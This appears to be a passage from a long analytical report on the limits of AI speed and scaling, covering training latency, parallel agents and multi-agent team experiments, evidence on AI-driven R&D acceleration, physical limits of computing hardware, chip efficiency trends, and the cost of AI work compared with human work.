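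On these assumptions, no number of chips could finish a larger run in time. The same arithmetic gives a minimum duration for smaller runs.

| Size of run | Successive updates | Shortest possible duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 million | 1.4 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 14 million | 14 hours |
| 10^29 FLOP | 140 million | 6 days |
| 10^31 FLOP | 1.4 billion | 60 days |

Actual runs take weeks or months because companies don't have enough chips to get near these times. Finishing 10^27 FLOP in 14 hours would take 19 million H100s even if every one ran at its full 10^15 FLOP/s. So a company can still train a model sooner by buying more chips.

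### Where efficiency starts to fall

Adding chips to a job becomes inefficient long before it stops making the job faster. In training, as in writing text, a chip stays busy only if it uses each number it reads from memory many times. For an H100 at 8-bit precision, that means working on tables at least about 900 numbers wide. Dividing a job among more chips makes each chip's tables smaller, so it uses each number fewer times. The connections between servers are slower than memory, and they become a bottleneck before memory does.

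Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the threshold where chips fall below 80 per cent of the speed a single chip can sustain alone. For a three-month run on H100s, they estimate it at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The figure for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia roughly tripled the arithmetic speed of its servers between the two generations but only doubled their network bandwidth. Beyond the threshold, eight times as many chips might still train a model about four times as fast, but at the latency wall the extra chips would make no difference.

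The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Run size at which efficiency falls |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| The fast links inside a server extended to all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| H100s as sold, with DeepSeek's faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10^33 |

A different guess about batch sizes changes the answer by a factor of more than 100,000, far more than either hardware improvement does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row rather optimistic. Training for six months instead of three would also quadruple the latency wall, because the largest possible run grows with the square of the training time.

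Current practice may lower this limit. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 480 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, which makes the model cheaper to run but requires more updates for the same amount of computation. If everything else stayed the same, a training run with that ratio would reach the limit at about 10^30 FLOP.

In 2024 the largest training run used about 10^26 FLOP, and the largest runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2026 would use roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The leading companies don't publish the figure, but about 10^27 is a reasonable guess for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. If growth continued at the same rate from there, runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about two years and the wall in about seven. Money may well run out sooner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would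 have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Waiting for attempts to finish

The 3.6-millisecond figure applies to training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own training data by attempting tasks, and an update can't use an attempt until it ends.

If the model writes 100,000 tokens per attempt at 54 tokens a second, each attempt takes 31 minutes, about 500,000 times the minimum for an ordinary update. A thousand successive updates then take three weeks, not counting time the model spends waiting for programs to run. If each attempt takes eight hours, a thousand updates take 11 months. More chips can run more attempts in parallel, which improves each update, but they can't make a single attempt finish sooner.

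Attempts also differ in length, so chips that finish early have to wait for the slowest. Engineers avoid this wait by letting chips start new attempts immediately and updating the model from attempts that a slightly older version made. Wei Fu and colleagues reported in 2025 that AReaL, a system built this way, trained up to 2.77 times as fast as systems that wait, on the same number of GPUs. But attempts by a version that is too old are a poor guide to how the current one should change. Higher serial speed shortens the wait directly, which gives developers a reason to pay for it in training as well as in use.

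### Many copies making separate attempts

A trained model is easy to copy, and a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies as agents, which work through tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. The simplest arrangement gives every agent the same task. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

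If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of fixing a program fault in a one-hour attempt, ten agents have a 40 per cent chance of producing a fix within the hour, 50 have a 92 per cent chance and 100 have a 99.4 per cent chance. One agent trying repeatedly would need 20 hours on average.

Making many attempts at a fix helps only if somebody can tell which one is right. Suppose the available tests pass one bad fix in a hundred. If 5 per cent of attempts are right, 100 attempts produce about five right fixes and one wrong one that passes, so a fix that passes is probably right. For a harder fault, where only 0.1 per cent of attempts are right, 1,000 attempts produce about one right fix and ten wrong ones that pass. Majority voting can't help either when the right answer is this rare.

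The formula is also wrong when attempts aren't independent, and copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks. A 5 per cent success rate over many tasks could mean that the model has a 5 per cent chance on each task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. In the second case, a hundred copies do no better than one.

Real results lie in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model try to fix real faults in software projects. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each. If every attempt had had a 15.9 per cent chance of success, whatever the fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The model's chance must have been close to zero on many of the faults it didn't fix.

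### Dividing a job among agents

Other jobs can be split into independent pieces. Say a company wants to find every unusual clause in 2,000 contracts, and an agent takes three minutes to read one. Writing the instructions takes 10 minutes and merging the findings takes 20. One agent needs 100.5 hours. A hundred agents read 20 contracts each and finish in an hour and a half, 67 times as fast. A thousand agents still need 36 minutes, because adding agents doesn't shorten the 30 minutes spent writing instructions and merging findings. This is Amdahl's law, which applies to agents as it does to processors. The number of tokens barely changes, so the company pays about the same for the reading however many agents it uses.

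Agents writing one large program have a harder time, because a decision about one part can break another. For example, a job might take one agent 100 hours. In a team of n, each agent would do 100/n hours of the work and spend another half hour keeping up with each of its n − 1 colleagues.

| Agents | Work each | Keeping up | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 0 | 100 hours |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
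| 14 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 24.5 | 26.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 100 |

A team of fourteen agents is fastest here, and 200 agents take as long as one. The half-hour is invented, but chips that share a layer follow the same pattern. If a coordinator knows what each agent needs and passes on only that, the fastest team can be considerably larger.

### When teams did worse than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with a fixed computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different figures separately, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. In web searches, agents that talked to one another directly scored 9 per cent higher than a single agent, while a team with a coordinator scored barely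 higher.

On PlanCraft, a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. The task requires crafting objects in order, and each step changes which materials are left. There was little work to divide among the agents, and the teams used part of a fixed budget to communicate. Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time, adding others usually helped little or did harm.

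*CooperBench* (2026) gave two programming agents different features to add to the same software and let them message each other. The pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than one agent adding both features alone. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

These experiments measure quality more than speed. A buyer with idle chips could let the team use more computation and might accept some loss of quality for an earlier result. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team led by Claude Opus 4 had beaten a single Opus 4 by 90 per cent on its own research questions. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for single agents, so some of the gain may have come from using more tokens. Newer models have also since surpassed the ones that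 produced all of these results.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had produced a proof that it can.

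Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the run. After hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

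TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest…* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all of them worked for 88 hours, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The true figure for this problem may be lower, since some agents may have started late or worked on something else.

No chain of reasoning in the run, whether by one agent or by several building on one another's work, can have lasted more than 88 hours. At 54 tokens a second, that would be about 17 million tokens in a row, though OpenAI's internal model may run at a different speed. People had failed to solve the problem for decades, but a model that could start with what mathematicians had already written did not need years of successive steps to solve it.

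Nobody ran a single agent for comparison, so we can't conclude that 10,000 agents worked 10,000 times as fast as one. A single agent might have needed a century, or it might have found the proof in a month if most of the 10,000 were repeating one another's failures. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because Lean can verify a correct proof and reject any number of wrong ones.

The starting point is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, with a great deal of help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company, and that OpenAI's approach was similar. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up users' data. Knowing which approach works can save a lot of searching,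 so if any such hint reached the agents, the 88 hours don't include all the work that led to the result.

### What has to wait for the world

Many jobs include steps that take the same time however many agents are available. Suppose a biologist does ten experiments in a row, each planned from the results of the last. Each takes two weeks in the laboratory and a week of analysis and planning. If agents cut the analysis and planning to an hour, the project shrinks from 30 weeks to just over 20. A thousand agents can't shorten it much further unless they find a way to run some experiments at the same time or skip some. They may well find one, since a better analysis can show that an experiment isn't needed, but they can't make the cells in the remaining experiments grow faster.

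Waiting for people to make decisions causes similar delays. If a manager takes two days to approve each change and each change depends on the one before, 50 changes take at least 100 days. A company can remove this delay by letting the agents decide, but then it has to trust their decisions.

AI research has both kinds of delay, along with training runs that last weeks, so it is a good place to see how much faster a whole job goes when AI takes over part of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's index of model ability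 had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

Those findings are consistent with each other. If programming takes a quarter of a research project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project goes only a third faster. If a person still has to steer most of the changes, the gain is smaller and could easily go unnoticed amid normal variation in the pace of progress.

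A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google had released four of these models between 13 October and 18 November.

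The interview and the safety report may both be right. Four releases in five weeks can come from one long period of research, and AI can contribute a lot to a model without making the next one arrive sooner. Things may also have changed in the meantime. But the report rests on a measured trend, which is stronger evidence of how fast research is going than an executive's remark about a "major factor."

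### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Evidence from another company points to a real speed-up. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

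METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't properly examine that conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, and that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models Anthropic had not released. Public measures may look steadier partly because they leave out such models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

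Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests run on chips. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy more chips for experiments, and those chips speed up research too. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half.

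The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

With the same chips, ten times as much labour gives only 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times as much gives 12.6 times. Doubling the pace without adding chips takes 3.5 times as much labour. The formula is the same whether the labour comes from people or from copies of a model.

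Even this may overstate what very large numbers of copies can do, because the formula puts no limit on how fast enough labour could make progress on a fixed set of chips. If researchers must train one model for three weeks before they know what to try next, they can complete at most 17 rounds in a year. More copies could choose better experiments for each round, and more chips could shorten the training until the time needed for its sequential updates set the limit.

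## Checking how much room physics leaves for better hardware

Better chips could make models faster and cheaper to run, but physics sets limits that no design can avoid. Erasing information and making fast changes both take energy, signals can't travel faster than light, and heat has to leave the machine. Chips made with present technology will reach practical limits much sooner.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

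Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The erased information passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012.

At 700 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, but the comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because a FLOP erases many bits. A multiplication uses hundreds of gates, and gates can lose information. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it.

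Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, count about 300 transistors in a compact circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. A 16-bit version needs about 16 times as many, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. If a tenth of them switch during a multiplication, it takes about 480 switches. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock ticks a second, which works out at 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP. If a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic and a tenth of that third switch, each FLOP takes about 5,000 switches, roughly ten times as many as the multiplier.

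A reliable switch also needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion would otherwise keep flipping bits. The table shows how these corrections shrink the gap, assuming that each switch erases one bit.

| What counts towards the minimum | Joules per 16-bit FLOP | Gap to the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 240 million times |
| 480 switches (the multiplier alone) | 1.4 × 10^-18 | 500,000 times |
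| 5,000 switches (with control circuits) | 1.4 × 10^-17 | 50,000 times |
| 5,000 switches at a reliable 10^-19 joules each | 5 × 10^-16 | 1,400 times |

The gap is even smaller for hardware that must run fast. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) shows that erasing bits quickly and with few errors releases much more heat than Landauer's minimum.

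A computer could in principle avoid the minimum by never erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation using only steps that can be run backwards. One suitable gate has three input bits and three output bits, and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but a large processor would need a thorough redesign. It would still produce some heat, and *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives a limit on its speed from how fast it can shed that heat and take in fresh energy.

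### The least time for a change

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes a second. The system must contain this energy but need not turn it into heat.

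Today's chips are far slower than this limit allows. A switch holding 10^-19 joules could change in 1.7 × 10^-15 seconds, while a real transistor takes about 10^-10 seconds, or about 60,000 times as long.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies the limit to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) uses half this rate per joule, the correct limit for a computation that passes through a long series of different states.

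To reach this speed, the laptop would have to convert all its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at over 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also describes a milder version made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and could perform about 10^40 operations a second. He offers no way to build either machine and says there is no guarantee that anyone ever will.

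The calculation shows that the basic laws of quantum mechanics won't stop chips from improving any time soon. It is much less informative about serial speed. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a laptop 10 centimetres wide, and in that time each bit could flip billions of times. If every step in a chain needs a result from the far side, even the ultimate laptop can complete only 3 billion steps a second. Lloyd therefore calls it "highly parallel", and notes that a long chain of steps would run faster on a smaller machine.

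### How far signals have to travel

Light travels 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock. The chip is about 29 millimetres across, so light could cross it in a sixth of a tick, although signals in its fine wires move more slowly. Light takes a microsecond, or about 1,800 ticks, to cross a data centre 300 metres long.

Present networks are much slower than the speed of light allows. In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, each hop between chips took one microsecond, but a signal covers a two-metre cable in about 10 nanoseconds. Electronics and software account for the rest. If engineers could remove all the extra delay, the best number of H100s would rise from 26 to about 550, and the maximum speed from 236 to about 4,500 tokens a second. The 4,500 figure is an upper limit for chips two metres apart with the H100's memory speed, and nobody can remove all the delay, but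 serial speed could still rise a lot without faster arithmetic.

Distance matters less in training. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a possible training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A signal in optical fibre takes about 30 milliseconds to make a round trip between sites 3,000 kilometres apart. A run of 10^27 FLOP with 14 million successive updates would take about five days longer if every update had to wait for one round trip.

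### Getting the heat out

An H100 chip gives off 700 watts of heat from an area of 814 square millimetres, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre. That is more than ten times as much heat per square millimetre as a 2-kilowatt hotplate 18 centimetres across. A chip can't run for long at a higher power than its cooling can remove, so its maximum sustained number of operations per second is the cooling power divided by the energy per operation.

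NVIDIA is already pushing hard against this limit with Rubin, its 2026 generation of GPUs. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that one Rubin GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for the previous generation, Blackwell. Liquid metal carries heat from the GPU's lid to a water-cooled plate. The 72 GPUs in a rack can together draw 166 kilowatts, and removing this heat takes about four litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees.

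Sandberg points out that a compact machine has less delay than a spread-out one but is harder to cool. Stacking circuits in three dimensions would shorten the distances between them. But a cube of circuits twice as wide has eight times the volume and only four times the surface, so each square millimetre of surface has to shed twice as much heat.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips ran faster without getting hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and the pattern is called Dennard scaling. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of its voltage. If engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in every direction and lower its voltage by the same factor, the energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.8. Twice as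 many transistors then fit on the chip, each can switch 1.4 times as often, and the total heat stays the same.

It ended because designers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering the voltage at which it turns on by 60 millivolts can increase the leak up to tenfold. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinking reduces the energy per switch only 1.4-fold, so a chip with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast would produce twice the heat. Manufacturers began raising clock speeds more slowly and put more processors on each chip instead.

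Intel sold a processor running at 3.8 billion clock ticks a second in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors now reach only about 6 billion. Nvidia's Rubin GPU runs at 2.38 billion. Computations that can be split into many parallel parts have kept getting faster, but long chains of simple steps have sped up far less.

Gains in energy efficiency also slowed. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling about every two years.

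### Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic

Smaller transistors use less energy, but wires don't improve in the same way. Charging a centimetre of wire on a chip takes about as much energy at a given voltage as it did in 2007, because its capacitance has hardly changed. Ho and colleagues give rough figures for modern processors:

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | 0.15 picojoules |
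| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Reading one bit from separate memory | 5 picojoules |

Reading a 16-bit weight takes 80 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), while the two FLOP that use it take 0.3. When a language model serves one user, fetching the weights therefore uses more than 250 times as much energy as the arithmetic. With 300 users in a batch, each weight takes part in 600 FLOP, which use 90 picojoules, about as much as reading the weight. Batching saves both energy and money because many users share each read.

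So even if a chip's arithmetic used much less energy, the chip could still use nearly as much in total as before when serving a single user. To lower that total, designers have to read fewer bits or move them shorter distances, as wafer-scale chips do.

### How much efficiency present technology has left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become if manufacturers kept to the present kind of transistor. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

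energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

They then chose a range of plausible best values for each quantity. For 4-bit arithmetic, they allowed 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP, 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per switch, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. Drawing values at random from all the ranges gave a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule. A 16-bit FLOP takes about 16 times as much energy, so the maximum for 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement.

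The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If chips improve by 40 per cent a year from the H100's release in 2022, they would reach a 40-fold limit around 2033, the 200-fold limit around 2038 and a 1,000-fold limit around 2043. These dates may be optimistic for language models, because the calculation covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out most of the energy used to fetch data from memory.

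At Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100, so ordinary silicon could become much more efficient than the brain before reaching the limit. At his high figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would remain about 17 times as efficient as the best 16-bit chip this technology allows.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether GPUs have peaked

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who helped develop methods for running models at low precision, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He thinks that people who expect rapid progress treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it is physical. His argument about hardware runs as follows:

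1. A computer has to bring distant information together before it can combine it. Smaller transistors make the combining cheaper but help much less with the moving.
2. GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits.
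3. These features are now nearly used up. Better ways of connecting chips in a rack still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. Exponentially better GPUs used to pay for this, but from now on costs have to grow exponentially instead.
5. Scaling therefore has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left before it becomes physically infeasible.

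Dettmers's definition of AGI also includes physical work, so his title makes a broader claim than the argument about chips. He does think present AI is useful, and in January 2026 he told his readers that agents should write more than 90 per cent of code and text.

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied that engineers are wasting most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's summary of his case, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of this unused capacity. Fu also argues that the models people judge today reflect older hardware, because companies trained them on earlier chips, and that clusters of more than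 100,000 new chips had yet to show their effect.

### Testing both against the hardware of 2026

Dettmers's claim holds up well for energy per operation at a fixed precision. The first, second and fourth figures below come from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026). The Rubin range follows from Rubin's specified speed and its two standard power settings.

| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion 16-bit FLOP |
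|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.70 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 0.44 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 0.45 to 0.58 |

Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years and about threefold in the next four, then stopped rising. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) likewise notes that Rubin isn't strictly more efficient than Blackwell, because it uses so much more power.

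NVIDIA partly chose this result. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin performs 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations as Blackwell but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations, because NVIDIA expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. At 8 bits, Rubin uses about 0.13 joules per trillion FLOP, compared with 0.35 for the H100. Efficiency therefore rose 2.7-fold in four years, or 28 per cent a year, slower than the historical 40 per cent. Designers can't keep shortening the formats for long, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

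His claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 looks wrong. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

Serial speed has also improved. NVIDIA lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. With that bandwidth and the same delay between chips, the earlier formula gives the 70-billion-parameter model a maximum speed of about 480 tokens a second on 8 chips, up from 236 on 26 chips.

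The performance of whole systems has grown faster than their raw computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In a May 2026 test, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput on an improved version of Blackwell as on the original. NVIDIA promises ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from the original Blackwell, but it labels its performance figures as subject to change. Some of these gains come from connections and software, where Dettmers did expect a little more progress.

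Companies could gain from using the idle capacity Fu describes, but only once. Raising utilization from 20 to 100 per cent would multiply useful computation by five, and a more realistic 70 per cent would multiply it by 3.5. Training computation for leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 3.5 covers about nine months of growth. Larger clusters can waste even more. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* relays a report by The Information that xAI used about 11 per cent of the arithmetic capacity of some 550,000 GPUs. When a model serves a single user, much of the arithmetic capacity is idle because it is waiting for memory, so better software can't recover all of it.

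His point about the lag fits the sales data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 an improved Blackwell chip brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Rubin was still ramping up to full production in the autumn, so we can learn little from models released in 2026 about what training on Rubin will achieve.

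Dettmers's deadline for scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show no slowdown in training computation or in its index of model ability. They also suggest that he overstates how much scaling depends on better chips. Training computation has grown fivefold a year while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so cheaper computation accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year. If computation stopped getting cheaper, costs would have to grow fivefold a year to keep up the pace. Companies would run out of money sooner, but they wouldn't reach a physical limit within a year or two.

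### Chips that work differently

The 200-fold limit applies only to digital chips that keep memory separate from arithmetic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Other designs could exceed it, and several have produced measured results. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) reports that specialised designs, such as chips that calculate inside their memory, have improved efficiency mainly in modest-sized systems, and that keeping efficiency high is harder than adding throughput.

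Neuromorphic chips have done well on small models. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that places memory beside each of its processing cores, classified images in 2023 with 25 times the energy efficiency of a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. But it holds only 224 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 150 chips even at 4 bits per weight. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip that communicates in spikes. Preliminary results showed up to three times the throughput and half the energy use of conventional language models on a small GPU. The models had different designs, which may explain part of the improvement.

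Analogue chips store each weight as an electrical property of a device, such as its resistance. Applying an input as a voltage multiplies it by the weight, and joining the wires adds up the results, so the weights never have to move. In 2023 IBM researchers transcribed speech this way with a network of 45 million weights spread over five chips. Optical processors multiply with light instead. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported one that performed 65.5 trillion operations a second and used about 80 watts.

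| Hardware | Operations per joule | Kind of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's optical processor | 0.8 × 10^12 | 16-bit block format |
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 16-bit |
| IBM's analogue chip | up to 12.4 × 10^12 | Analogue |
| Rubin at 2,300 watts | 15 × 10^12 | 4-bit |

The optical processor used more energy per operation than an H100, partly because it still needs electronics to convert numbers into light and back. The analogue chip used far less than the H100, but Rubin has since caught up with it at 4 bits, which is a fairer comparison because the analogue chip has limited precision. Neither technology has yet run a model close in size to the leading ones.

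A chip built for a single model has given the clearest gain in serial speed. The Taalas chip generates 17,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, about 18 times Erdil's predicted maximum for an 8-billion-parameter model on H100s. The weights are part of the chip, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 125 such chips, and signals would have to pass between them. The buyer also can't load a better model when one appears. Such a chip makes sense for a job that a fixed model does well enough and will keep doing for years, but leading models now become outdated within months.

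## Comparing cost with human work and testing for a hidden bottleneck

Better hardware makes tokens cheaper, but buyers care about the cost of finished work. An AI system is economically feasible for a task if it can meet the required standard for no more than the task would otherwise cost. Judging this requires knowing the price of human work, the number of tokens used, the price per token, the share of attempts that succeed, and the cost of checking the attempts.

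### The cost of one accepted result

If somebody has to check every attempt, then on average

cost per accepted result = (tokens × price per token + checking) ÷ success rate.

Checking is inside the brackets because the checker also spends time on failed attempts. If an automatic test rejects all the failures, a person checks only the attempt that passes, and the cost falls to tokens × price ÷ success rate + checking.

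Suppose a company wants to fix a fault in its software. An engineer who costs $120 an hour would need two hours, for a total of $240. The company could instead use an agent running Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In one attempt, the agent runs the model 40 times, rereading about 75,000 tokens each time, for a total of 3 million input tokens, and writes 150,000 tokens. The input costs $24 and the output $6, so an attempt costs $30. Discounts for text the model has just read would lower this. An engineer then spends half an hour checking each attempt, which costs another $60. If half the attempts are right, an accepted fix costs on average ($30 + $60) ÷ 0.5, or $180.

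| Change to the example | Cost per accepted fix |
|---|---|
| None | $180 |
| Tokens at half the price | $150 |
| Tokens free | $120 |
| Tests reject every wrong fix | $120 |
| 80 per cent of attempts are right | $113 |
| Checking takes 10 minutes | $100 |
| 30 per cent of attempts are right | $300 |

Checking makes up two-thirds of the cost here, and the success rate scales the whole cost. Making tokens free would save less than cutting the checking time to ten minutes.

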